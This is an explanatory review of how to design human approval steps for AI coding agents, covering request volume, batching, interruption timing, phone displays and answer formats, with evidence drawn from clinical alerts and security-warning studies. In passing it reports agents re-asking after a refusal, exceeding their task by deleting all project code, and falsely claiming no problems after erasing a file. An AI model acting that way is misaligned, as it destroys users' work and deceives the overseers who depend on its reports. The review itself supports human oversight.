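Approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. This is the best argument against the explanation that approvals rose because the agents wrote better code, since the date should have mattered if new versions of the agents had caused the rise. But experience and date increase together for every reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. People may also learn which tasks an agent does well and assign it more of those,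 in which case approvals could rise with experience because the code they see is better, even if they review it just as carefully.

The median wait before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue and does not show how long anyone spent reading. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so the rise of 14.5 percentage points cannot be used to estimate any loss of care. Habituation is still a reasonable worry, because the catch rate in Anthropic's test fell while the commands stayed just as dangerous. To find out whether code reviewers change in the same way, researchers would have to plant equally serious defects early and late in each reviewer's experience.

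### Counting requests and removing repeats

A few sources often produce most of the load. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 interrupting alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One warned doctors that nobody had verified a patient's medications, but it appeared when they opened the record before the pharmacist had finished verifying them. Another surged around the time the clinic ended universal masking, although nobody had changed it.

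The log for an approval step should record who received each request, which agent and rule produced it, what the action was and how the person answered. The team can then count each person's daily requests across all agents and sort them by rule. It should first review the rules that produce the most requests and almost no refusals. A low refusal rate alone doesn't justify removing a rule, because approvers may be missing harmful actions. Someone needs to check a sample of the approved actions, as the clinical reviewers did with overrides.

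The count of requests should start before a new approval rule goes live. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital, including staff who design and govern alerts. The hospital runs new alerts silently for a few weeks, sometimes up to a month, and records when they would have fired. A silent trial of an approval rule would show how many requests it would add to each person's day. However, the staff seldom changed or retired old alerts. Giving every approval rule an owner and a review date would help prevent the same neglect.

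The next step is to remove repeat requests. If an approver has allowed an agent to run a project's tests, the software can allow the same command again for the rest of that task. The command, its target and the content of any script it runs should all match. If the agent has edited the script since the approval, the request is new, even though the command looks identical.

An agent that rewords a refused request and asks again gives the approver a second chance to make a mistake. The software should keep the first refusal in force for the rest of the task unless the approver reopens it. Reminders about unanswered requests also increase the number of prompts the approver receives. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) found that postponing an alert saved clinicians no time compared with completing it, partly because postponed alerts fired again. It suggested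 limiting an alert to two or three appearances per visit. If the approver still hasn't answered after the last reminder, the agent's action should stay on hold.

### What fewer safe requests do to the numbers

Research on alarms outside medicine, which Ancker and colleagues summarise, has found that frequent false alarms make people less responsive. People may adjust how often they act on an alarm to how often it has been right. Removing safe requests changes that experience. Take approver A from the earlier example, who refused 7 of 10 harmful requests and 20 of 990 acceptable ones. If A's catch rate and false refusal rate stay the same while the team removes only safe requests, the numbers change as follows:

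| Requests | Harmful | Share harmful | Refusals | Share of refusals that are right | Time per request in the same total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 27 | 26% | 8 seconds |
| 250 | 10 | 4% | about 12 | 59% | 32 seconds |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | about 9 | 79% | 80 seconds |

The first row assumes eight seconds per request, roughly the time people took in Yan's experiment. In the last row, A has ten times as long for each decision, and most refusals stop something harmful. These changes don't raise the catch rate by themselves, but it would rise if A used the extra time to check more, or became more willing to refuse because harmful requests are no longer so rare. The modest gains at Brigham and Women's Hospital are a reason not to count on a large improvement.

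The calculation also assumes that the team removes only requests for harmless actions. If its new rules let one of the ten harmful actions run without a prompt, A has to catch seven of the remaining nine, or 78% instead of 70%, to stop as many as before. If the rules let three through, A has to catch all seven that are left. A team should test a rule on known harmful actions before using it to cut requests, and report the number of harmful actions stopped as well as the catch rate.

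### Combining actions, and when it backfires

An agent that needs approval to delete eleven branches can send eleven prompts or one plan that lists them all. The plan is usually easier to judge, because the approver sees the purpose once and can notice a branch that doesn't belong. Similarly, some clinicians whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed wanted non-urgent alerts in batches so that they could deal with them in one go. The study did not test whether batches improve decisions.

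The commercial system at Brigham and Women's Hospital shows a risk of batching. It displayed the alerts for several orders together when the clinician signed, and one click could override them all. The old system had required a separate answer to each alert. Wright and colleagues list this change among the likely reasons for the drop in acceptance, though they could not isolate its effect. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians made more inappropriate overrides when more non-critical alerts arrived at the same time.

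Batching also makes it harder to see how much there is to check. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, a batch of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one that is. Approving the batch after a glance is therefore much riskier than approving a single action that way. Refusing a batch because of one harmful action blocks the 19 acceptable ones too, which makes refusal unattractive.

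A batch should contain actions of one kind that serve one purpose, such as deleting branches that the agent has confirmed are merged. Approvers need to be able to reject individual items. An action that is hard to undo, shares data outside the organisation or changes somebody's access should get its own request, so that it is not listed among routine actions. The approval should cover only the listed actions on the listed targets, and if the agent departs from the plan, it has to ask again.

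### Setting a budget

No study has established how many requests a person can handle well. Khan and Schnipper call the optimal volume of clinical alerts unknown, and Anthropic's comparison of prompts before and after the fiftieth does not show that 50 is a safe limit. A team can still work out a starting figure from the time available. If an approver can spare 30 minutes a day and a careful decision takes 90 seconds, the figure is 20 requests a day. If a decision takes five minutes because the approver has to open a file or ask a colleague, the figure is six.

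A combined request should count toward the limit according to how long it takes to check. Otherwise a team can stay within the limit by packing 200 actions into ten batches. Teams should base the time per decision on people who are checking properly, because the current average may only measure how fast people click.

If agents produce 60 requests and the approver's limit is 20, the other 40 actions should wait while the team finds out which rules or agents produced them. Approving the 40 automatically or sending all 60 to the approver would defeat the purpose of asking for approval. The team can often make an action safe enough to need no approval, for example by giving the agent a disposable copy of the repository, where deletions do no harm. If the remaining requests all need a person's judgement, the team needs more approvers or fewer agents running at once. Urgent and severe requests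 should still reach someone after the limit is reached. A limit that is regularly reached is too low for the work the agents are doing.

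## Choosing the moment to interrupt the approver

Even someone who gets only 20 approval requests a day is usually doing something else when one arrives. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one developer describes running three to eight agents at once in a grid of terminals, and another starts long jobs on four projects while writing. Software can often adjust when it interrupts an approver. Researchers have tested the effect of timing in randomised experiments, though with security messages instead of agent requests.

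### How one task interferes with another

Suppose an agent asks to push code to a shared branch while a developer is renaming five functions. The developer is holding the last three names in working memory, which keeps a few items for as long as the person rehearses them. To judge the request, the developer has to recall from long-term memory that a push to this branch starts a release. Rehearsing the names and judging the request compete for the same attention and memory, and psychologists call the resulting loss of performance dual-task interference.

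Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, describe two explanations for it. In the capacity-sharing model, both tasks draw on one limited pool of mental capacity, so each gets less than it needs. In the bottleneck model, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done less well. Under either model, the developer may read every word of the prompt and still not recall the fact that makes the push dangerous, which lowers d′. The three names will also fade from memory, so the developer has a reason to answer quickly, which may move the cutoff towards approval.

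### Warnings during and after a memory task

In their first experiment, Jenkins and colleagues taught 24 people which browser permissions to treat as malicious. Everyone had to pass a quiz without a mistake before starting. Each person then lay in a brain scanner and judged 54 permission warnings, with about seven seconds for each. They had to reject any warning that listed a malicious permission and accept the rest.

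For 18 of the warnings, participants memorised a seven-digit code, judged the warning while keeping the code in mind, and then picked the code from a list. For another 18, they picked the code from the list before judging the warning. The remaining 18 came without a code. Participants went against their training on 22.9% of the warnings that interrupted the memory task, 8.8% of those that came just after it, and 7.4% of those without a code. The difference between 8.8% and 7.4% could easily be due to chance.

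Moving the warning to the end of the memory task delayed it by only about 15 seconds. An approver who needs to finish a sentence or a line of code may therefore benefit from a very short delay.

The percentages are the shares of wrong answers among all 432 warnings in each condition (99, 38 and 32), so they appear to combine two errors, accepting malicious permissions and rejecting acceptable ones. If half the warnings were malicious and both errors were equally common, d′ would have been about 1.5 during the memory task and 2.7 just after it. If most of the extra errors during the task were acceptances, part of the change was a shift in the participants' cutoff for accepting a permission.

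The scans fit the idea that interruption impairs recall. When a warning interrupted the memory task, participants had less activity in the medial temporal lobe, which people need for remembering facts, than when a warning came without a code. Participants with a larger drop in activity also had a larger rise in errors. The drop accounted for about 27% of the variation in that rise, but this figure is rough because there were only 24 participants.

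Rehearsing seven digits probably takes up more working memory than most office work, so the effect on an ordinary approver may be smaller. The participants had also just memorised the rules, while approvers who learned them months ago may find them harder to recall at any time.

### Ignoring a message or giving a hasty yes

In a second, more realistic experiment, Jenkins and colleagues had 856 people watch a 30-second video in their own browser, describe it on another website and copy a confirmation code to collect a dollar each. At one of nine moments, chosen at random for each person, a copy of a real Chrome message appeared, offering to remove unwanted software.

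| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| While waiting for a file to process | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| On switching to another website | 46% |
| On the way to close the window | 74% |
| While typing | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the code | 87% |

Even the worst moment between tasks was much better than the best moment during one. The two waiting periods were also clearly better than the other three moments between tasks, so it may be better to interrupt approvers while their own tests are running than when they move from one job to the next. The 74% is partly an effect of the method, because closing the page also removed the message.

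These figures count people who neither ran the tool nor dismissed the message. Dismissing it counted as a response because some people in a pilot test had suspected that the message was itself malware. At an approval step the action waits, so ignoring the request for an hour usually only leaves the agent idle. A hasty yes from someone who wants the prompt out of the way is more dangerous, and the second experiment did not measure how often that happens. The first experiment is closer to an approval step because its warnings had right and wrong answers.

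People who answered the message in the middle of a task moved the cursor faster and more directly than people who answered between tasks. Jenkins and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less thought. But only 77 people answered mid-task, compared with 303 between tasks. Most people who received the message mid-task never responded, so those who did may have been unusual in other ways.

Some readers suspected bias because Google's engineers helped choose the nine moments and the company had given the researchers a grant. Anthony Vance, one of the researchers, replied in the comments on Schneier's *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings* (2016) that the grant was not for this problem and that the team ran both experiments independently. One of these readers also objected that the message looked like an optional tip. Vance agreed that the wording was mild and thought this made the effect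 of timing more convincing. But a mild message is easier to put off, so timing may matter less for a prompt that names a serious danger.

### Interruptions in hospitals

In *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions*, Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) followed 36 doctors in a Sydney emergency department for 120 hours. Observers recorded every task, interruption and period of multitasking. A pharmacist who had not seen these records then checked the 239 medication orders that 28 of the doctors wrote. The pharmacist found 208 errors, nearly all of them minor. Of these, 181 were procedural, such as a missing maximum dose, and 27 were clinical, such as the wrong drug.

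The table compares error rates with and without each condition. A ratio of 2 means twice as many errors per order, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

| Condition | Procedural errors | Clinical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted while prescribing | 1.08 (0.77–1.51) | 2.82 (1.23–6.49) |
| Multitasking while prescribing | 1.86 (1.35–2.56) | 1.91 (0.79–4.65) |
| Less sleep than usual, compared with average sleep | 1.33 (0.76–2.30) | 16.44 (4.84–55.81) |

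Interrupted doctors made almost three times as many clinical errors but showed no clear difference in procedural errors. Westbrook and colleagues suggest that interruptions interfere more with choosing the right treatment, which is the harder part of the task. For multitasking, the ratios for the two kinds of error are nearly equal, and the clinical ratio is uncertain mainly because there were so few clinical errors. Doctors who did better on a test of working memory made fewer errors of both kinds.

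The size of the sixteenfold ratio for poor sleep is unreliable, because only 11 observation sessions involved a doctor who reported sleeping less than usual. The same statistical model puts the clinical error rate of the most junior doctors at 56 times that of consultants, with an interval from 4 to 761, so it is estimating too much from 27 errors.

Observation also cannot establish that the interruptions caused the errors. A complicated patient gives nurses more reasons to interrupt and the doctor more chances to choose the wrong drug. An order that takes longer to write also leaves more time for interruptions. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age as a rough indicator of complexity, but age misses much of what makes a case difficult.

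Experiments that assign interruptions at random have found less evidence of harm. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which a total of 150 hospital residents diagnosed written cases with or without interruptions. In the second and largest, residents had to answer a colleague's question in the middle of a case and could not reread the first part afterwards. They took longer than the uninterrupted group, but their diagnoses were as good (0.95 against 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 2). A review, *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, found links between interruptions and both workload and delay, but only one of its studies reported an association with higher error rates.

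Most of this research measures mistakes in the interrupted task. An approval request is itself the interruption, so how well people handle the interrupting task is more relevant. *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* (Soares, Price and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 35 emergency physicians. They watched videos of a student presenting patients, and every minute the video paused for 15 seconds while they read a different patient's test result. Some of these results were heart tracings, a few of which came from patients having a heart attack. Later, the physicians read a second set of results without interruptions or a time limit.

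Physicians caught 82% of the heart attacks when the tracings interrupted the video and 81% when they did not. Overall accuracy was 89% with interruption and 91% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Interruption did seem to matter for tracings that physicians were unsure about, which they read less accurately when interrupted.

Physicians have years of practice at recognising a heart attack on a tracing and had the evidence in front of them, while the participants in the scanner had to recall a list they had just learned. An approver who sees a familiar test command is probably more like the physicians, so timing may make little difference. Timing is likely to matter more when the approver has to remember which database is live or what a colleague said about a branch.

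### When coding agents interrupt developers

Recent studies of coding tools more often measure whether developers welcome an interruption than whether they decide well. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions about code quality during five days of normal work. Developers opened 52% of the 155 suggestions that appeared after a commit, when a developer saves a finished set of changes. Of the 39 suggestions that appeared after they had declined an AI edit, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%.

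Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since a commit is a natural break. But the suggestions also differed, and someone who has just declined one AI edit has less reason to want another, whatever the moment. In the team's earlier interviews with seven developers, people often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disagreed with the suggestions. Some refusals of agent requests may have the same cause, so bad timing could also raise the false refusal rate.

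Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied breaks in the agent's work instead of the person's. Checking every step takes too long, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The paper's model places checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find a mistake and redo the work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The experiment was about repairing an agent's mistakes, so it doesn't show whether people would refuse more harmful actions.

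Commercial tools seem to make little use of such research. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, reviewed public material on five widely used coding agents and found no meaningful estimate of how much an interruption disrupts the developer. They propose that an agent should interrupt only when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption, but they have not yet tested the idea.

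### Timing a request

When the software should interrupt the approver depends first on whether the request can wait. Whoever writes an approval rule should state what happens if nobody answers for an hour. Deleting old branches can usually wait until after lunch, but a request to stop a job that is overwriting customer records needs an immediate answer.

For a request that can wait, the software should look for a natural break, such as when the approver has just committed code, sent a message, ended a call or started a test run that will take a few minutes. Bui and Evangelopoulos also suggest using the pace of editing, the calendar and whether the person has recently postponed other prompts. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a programming assistant that steps in when the user is idle, but someone who isn't typing may be thinking hard, reading or out of the room. Signals like these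 reveal a lot about how someone works, so the approver's own device should process them and send the approval system only whether the person is free.

Many teams will not be able to detect breaks reliably, especially if the approver works on several machines. A simple alternative is to show a small count of waiting requests and let the approver open them when ready. Approvers know when they have finished a step, but they may forget to check the count. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that developers running several agents did not notice when one had stalled or needed input. A reminder at the next likely break would help.

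Some requests cannot wait for a break but can wait half a minute. For these, the software should show a quiet notice first and open the full prompt only when the approver clicks on it. This gives the approver time to finish the line or write down what they were about to do, so they don't have to remember it. The prompt should never take over the keyboard while someone is typing, because an Enter keypress meant for another window could approve a command.

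When the approver turns to the request, the prompt should name the project, repeat the task in the user's words, and summarise what the agent has done since the approver last looked. The 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* regularly used several agents at once and had trouble keeping track of which session was working on which feature. Developers who tried the *ParallelPilot* tool said it made context easier to recover, but this is only their impression and doesn't show that they made better decisions.

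An approver may also have to leave in the middle of reading a request. Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion* summarises a study by Westbrook and colleagues, in which interruptions affected 11% of emergency doctors' tasks. The doctors appeared to spend less time on interrupted tasks, and they delayed or never resumed a significant share of them. A half-read request should stay pending and reopen at the beginning, so that the approver doesn't continue from a point they may misremember.

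### What waiting costs

*LHAW* (2026), a study of agents with incomplete instructions, lists three drawbacks of asking a person a question: it interrupts them, it delays the agent's work, and they lose trust in the agent if it asks too often. Holding a request for a better moment makes the interruption less disruptive but lengthens the delay.

A rough calculation can help a team compare waiting for a natural break with interrupting the approver immediately. Suppose an approver supervises four agents, each of which needs an answer after every hour of work. If the approver has a natural break every 30 minutes and requests arrive at random, the average wait is 15 minutes. Each agent is then idle for 15 minutes out of every 75, or a fifth of the time. If the approver answers immediately instead, they will be interrupted about four times an hour. According to research cited by Bui and Evangelopoulos,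 someone fixing a bug takes 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption. At 10 minutes each, the approver would lose about 40 minutes of every hour.

For most teams, an idle agent costs far less than a developer who gets nothing done. But an approver probably needs much less than ten minutes to recover from glancing at a familiar command. If recovery takes one minute, the approver loses only four minutes an hour, and delaying these requests is harder to justify.

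Delay can also ruin an agent's work if the agent carries on without an answer. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it at different points. On one set of tool-use tasks, when agents lacked a clear goal and got the information a tenth of the way through, they succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. That fell to 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as the 40% for agents that never got it. When the missing information was which data to use, success fell more slowly, from 46% at a tenth to 36% at the halfway point, compared with 33% without it. The groups were small, so the figures may be imprecise.

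In these tests the agents kept working on a wrong assumption until the answer came. An agent that stops at an approval step doesn't waste work this way. A team that lets agents continue while a request is pending should limit them to steps that don't depend on the answer. Questions about the goal should come at the start, while the user still has the task in mind.

Held requests can also pile up during a long meeting. Four agents that stop whenever they need approval can leave at most four requests waiting, but if they go on with other work, they may leave dozens, and the approver will be tempted to clear them all at once. The software should present requests one at a time, except for actions that belong in the same batch. Each hold needs a maximum length that depends on the action's deadline, and requests that would wake the approver need a separate rule.

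The situation may change while a request is held. A branch that was safe to delete at ten o'clock may contain a colleague's new work by noon. Before showing the request, the software should check the action's target again and update the description, and it should repeat the check just before the action runs.

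## Choosing the device and what the request shows

Even a well-timed request may reach the approver on a phone, where the screen is smaller and the app often shows less of the request. In shopping experiments that separated these two changes, missing information did more harm than the small screen.

### Approving from a phone or a chat message

Several makers of coding agents support approval from a phone. GitHub's *About remote control* gives the example of a developer who steps away from their workstation and approves permission requests from Copilot, its coding agent, to keep a long task moving. Anthropic's *Remote Control* describes a session that keeps running on the developer's computer while a phone or browser shows the same conversation. For a project under version control, the phone can also show the changes the agent has made so far, but this display can't show what a pending command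 will do.

The phone may also show a request without the task that explains it. If the developer switches the terminal to another conversation, the phone receives that conversation's new messages but not its title or earlier history.

An optional setting accepts answers only from registered devices and requires a sign-in from the past 18 hours, which the user can renew with a fingerprint or face scan. This helps confirm who is answering, but not whether they understood the request.

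Approval requests sent as chat messages show even less. Anthropic's *Channels reference* explains how developers can forward requests to apps such as Telegram and Discord. The message contains an ID, a description of the action and a preview of its input, such as a shell command. The dialog on the computer stays open, and the software applies whichever answer arrives first.

Older versions of the software cut the preview to 200 characters, so the approver never saw the end of a long command. Current versions show up to 3,500 characters of each part of the input. If a part is longer, they show its beginning and end, with a count of the characters left out. On a phone that fits 40 characters to a line, 3,500 characters fill nearly 90 lines. The software also turns line breaks into spaces, which makes a script harder to read. It masks recognisable access keys, but never masks text containing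 a file path, web address or shell syntax, because the mask might hide what the person is approving.

Happier makes an app for phone approvals. Its guide, *How to approve Claude permissions from your phone*, recommends the app because it shows requests in context, but concedes that it is "still easy to rush the decision on mobile". The company gives no data, so this is only informed opinion.

### The small screen and the missing information

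Papismedov and Fink (2019), in *Do Consumers Make Less Accurate Decisions When They Use Mobiles?*, separated the effect of the device from that of the display. They asked 130 engineering students to choose a hotel room on a website built for the experiment. Each student first divided 100 points among eight features, such as price and distance from the centre, and gave a preferred value for each feature that mattered to them. The researchers used these answers to rank 11 hotels for each student, then counted how many ranked above the one the student chose.

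Students were randomly assigned to use their own phone or a laboratory computer. Each student chose a hotel twice, from a different set of hotels each time. One list showed all eight features of every hotel, while the other showed only price, distance and number of stars unless students opened a hotel's page to see the rest. In a second experiment with 174 other students, the short list showed either the three features the student cared about most or the three they cared about least.

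| Average number of better hotels passed over | Full list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, computer | 1.97 | 2.49 |
| Experiment 1, phone | 2.03 | 2.59 |
| Experiment 2, computer | 1.93 | 2.89 |
| Experiment 2, phone | 1.93 | 3.36 |

With the full list, students did about as well on a phone as on a computer, even though the phone's screen showed 88 facts. The short list made their choices worse on both devices. Papismedov and Fink conclude that the display, not the device, causes the loss of accuracy.

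There is strong evidence on the display but weaker evidence that the device makes no difference. The statistical model for the first experiment is compatible with anything from 13% fewer to 19% more missed hotels on a phone. In the second experiment, phone users missed about 13% more, which could be due to chance. That gap appeared only with the short list, so a small screen may make it harder to find information that the first page leaves out.

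Students could see the missing details with one tap. They opened more hotel pages when they had the short list, but not enough to make up for the difference. They also reported feeling less burdened by the short list, even though they made worse choices with it. An approver may likewise prefer a short prompt because it omits the fact that would have made them hesitate.

Students missed about 1.7 times as many hotels with the most relevant features as with the full list, and about twice as many with the least relevant features. These estimates come from a model that adjusts for how many pages students opened and how burdened they felt. Showing the most relevant features rather than the least relevant seemed to help, but the difference could be due to chance.

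Choosing a hotel is a matter of taste, and none of the listed facts hides a danger, so we can't infer much from the size of the effect about how many harmful commands an approver would miss. But an approver who has to open a second page to learn what a command will delete faces the same obstacle as the students.

### Who chooses to use a phone

*Thinking Fast and Thinking Slow* (2023) tested whether using a phone makes people think less carefully. Its 823 participants, all students, answered puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. One puzzle was what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The correct answer is second, but the tempting one is first. Approvers sometimes need the same restraint when an agent's command looks routine but isn't.

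| How people got their device | People | Correct on a computer | Correct on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose it themselves | 342 | 60.4% | 52.7% |
| Assigned at random | 171 | 59.4% | 59.0% |
| Used both | 310 | 59.5% | 59.2% |

Phone users did worse only when people chose their own device. That difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for gender and how much people said they relied on intuition. Among people who used both devices, a true difference of more than about three percentage points is unlikely.

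The one sign of haste was that people who used both devices gave the tempting wrong answers about four seconds faster on the phone, though not more often. The speed difference was statistically significant in one analysis and narrowly missed significance in a simpler one.

The study kept almost everything constant except the device. The puzzles had the same narrow layout on both devices and fitted on one screen, and the researchers excluded people who answered on a bus or while walking. The results are good evidence that using a phone doesn't in itself make people careless, but they don't cover long requests or distracting surroundings.

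The same paper reviews 79 earlier studies, and the review suggests that long or difficult material is riskier to handle on a phone. In one of those studies, people did worse on phones only when the task placed a heavy load on their thinking. In another, investors judged company reports less well on a phone than on a computer, and also less well than in a phone version that needed less scrolling. The review also cites a study in which fake news drew more interaction on phones. This is weak evidence that people are worse at spotting deception on a phone, because they may comment on a false story without believing it.

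### Riskier purchases by phone

Records of real decisions show a much larger difference between devices. In *Smart(Phone) Investing?*, Kalda, Loos and colleagues (2021) studied clients of two German banks between 2010 and 2017, including more than 15,000 who had used a trading app. They compared purchases the same investor made by phone and by other means in the same month.

Purchases by phone were 8 percentage points more likely to be of "lottery-type" assets, which are cheap and volatile and offer a small chance of a large gain. The average for phone users was 12%. Phone purchases were also 12 percentage points more likely to be of assets in the top tenth for performance over the past year, compared with an average of 17%.

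Because each investor is compared with themselves, the result can't be explained by bolder people choosing phones. It also can't be explained by an investor becoming richer or more adventurous from one month to the next. But investors chose which purchases to make by phone. Someone who hears about a soaring share over lunch may buy it immediately by phone, then make a long-planned fund purchase at a computer that evening. The phone purchase would be riskier even if the phone had no effect on the investor's judgement.

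Kalda and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. If investors had only moved their risky purchases to the phone, their other purchases should have become safer after the app appeared. Those purchases became riskier, if anything, including when the researchers compared iPhone and Android users, whose apps launched at different times. This is good evidence that investors weren't just moving purchases from one device to another. It suggests that having the app led them to take more risk overall, but it doesn't show that they judge the same purchase worse on a phone.

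Much of the gap also came from when people traded and what they bought. The 8-point difference in lottery-type assets fell to 3.2 points when the researchers controlled for the hour of the trade, and to 2.4 when they controlled for the class of asset instead. Across the measures of risk, the phone effect was on average 80% larger between 5 and 10 p.m. than during market hours, which Kalda and colleagues attribute partly to tiredness and more relaxed surroundings. The effects on iPads were similar to those on iPhones, so screen size doesn't seem to be the cause, although the researchers could not match trades within the same month for that comparison.

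The study is a limited guide to approval decisions, because a risky purchase isn't necessarily a mistake and because an investor starts a trade, while an approver responds to a proposal. It is more useful as a warning about interpreting approval logs. If a team finds that its approvers allow more actions by phone than at a desk, the approvers may be answering the easy requests by phone and leaving the hard ones for later. Comparing each approver only with themselves doesn't solve this problem, because the same person may sort requests this way.

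### Facts the approver needs

On any device, a command can be a poor description of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of file damage by agents, reproduces an approval prompt from OpenAI's Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a script that checks whether the file exists, prepares an error message, edits the file, then searches it. The edit comes after about 85 characters of error checking. A single line giving the file's name and the old and new text would have been enough.

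The reports in that study suggest which facts a request should include:

- **Scope.** Of the reports that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% affected something outside the project folder.
- **Reversibility.** Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, 40% of cases were beyond repair.
- **Origin.** In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. One agent was supposed to delete only files it had created, and deleted all the project's code. An approver can notice this more easily if the request repeats the user's original words.

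The agent is an unreliable source for these facts. In one reported case, an agent erased a file and immediately said that no problems had occurred. Software that observes the files directly is a better source. One such system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed a list of what the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. In its developers' tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents found and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject them.

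Reviewing results in this way can replace many approvals of individual commands, but only for changes the software can hold back. Reading a password and sending an email are irreversible, so those actions still need a decision beforehand.

### When a clearer display raises only confidence

A better layout may not lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on checking a web-browsing agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

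In the first study, participants used the agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the layouts, but people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A request should therefore put the effect of an action above the agent's reasons for it.

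In the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full log of the agent's work, with links to the evidence for each. Every participant used both the standard log and the new interface to judge answers, half of which were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's averages.

| | Standard log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
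| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new interface, overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants accepted two more correct answers. They still caught 54% of the errors. They found errors faster, but were more confident when they missed one. With only 12 participants, the true effects could be much smaller or larger.

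Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The marks reflected the agent's own account, so an unmet requirement still got one if the agent mistakenly reported it as met. An approval request can avoid this by using separate labels for what software has measured, what the agent has reported and what is unknown. A check mark should appear only beside something that a source other than the agent has confirmed.

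### Rewriting a shell command for a phone

Suppose a developer asks an agent to publish a new home page. The agent proposes to copy the finished site to the web server with rsync, a common program for copying files between machines. The developer's phone shows this notification:

`Permission needed: rsync -a --delete build/ web1:/srv/site/`

The `--delete` option removes every file in the destination folder that isn't in the new version. On this server, the folder also holds documents that customers have uploaded. An approver who knows rsync will recognise the option, but even on a large monitor the command doesn't show that the folder contains those documents.

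A better request would look like this:

| | What the phone shows |
|---|---|
| Effect | Deletes 2,314 files and updates 12 on the live website |
| Scope | Server web1, outside the project folder. All 2,314 deleted files are customer uploads |
| Reversibility | Last backup 6 days ago. 140 of the files are newer and would be lost |
| Origin | Your request at 14:02: "Publish the new home page" |
| Command | `rsync -a --delete build/ web1:/srv/site/` |

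The approver can now see that publishing a page would destroy customers' documents, even without knowing rsync. The whole request fits on one phone screen. The hotel experiments suggest that approvers would catch more harmful actions with this version, but those experiments didn't test agent requests.

Software can collect most of these facts without asking the agent. It can run rsync in a trial mode that lists the changes without making them, compare the files with the backup records, and copy the developer's words from the conversation. If the software can't determine the effect, the request should make that plain, because a reassuring guess would be worse than no description. For example, the request could read, "Effect unknown. This script can change any file in your home folder."

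The notification on the locked screen can be as short as "Delete 2,314 files on the live website?", but it should have no approve button, so that the approver has to open the full request first. The desktop version should show the same facts in the same order, so that approvers learn where to look. If the facts don't fit on a phone screen, the request can wait until the approver is at a desk.

### How the approver answers

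The answers an approver can choose from also matter. When automatic review is available, some shell command prompts in Anthropic's Claude Code include an option to approve the command and switch the whole session to automatic review. But an answer sent through a chat app applies only to that request. Limiting answers to a single request is safer on any phone, where it is easy to tap the wrong button. For the website, useful answers would be to refuse, to publish without deleting anything, or to allow the command once.

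Phone sign-in is a precedent for asking for more than a tap. With number matching, the sign-in screen shows a number that the user has to type into an app on their phone. The user can't approve by reflex, and the number ties the answer to that sign-in.

Anthropic's chat approvals similarly include five random letters in each request, and the approver replies "yes" or "no" followed by those letters. The software ignores an answer that doesn't match an open request, so a late "yes" can't approve a different action. This is especially useful when several agents send requests to the same chat.

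However, the letters appear in the same message as the command, so an approver can copy them without reading anything else. An approval step could instead require the developer to type a fact about the consequences, such as the number of files the rsync command would delete. Typing 2,314 would make them look at the number, though it wouldn't make them ask whether the deletion was right.

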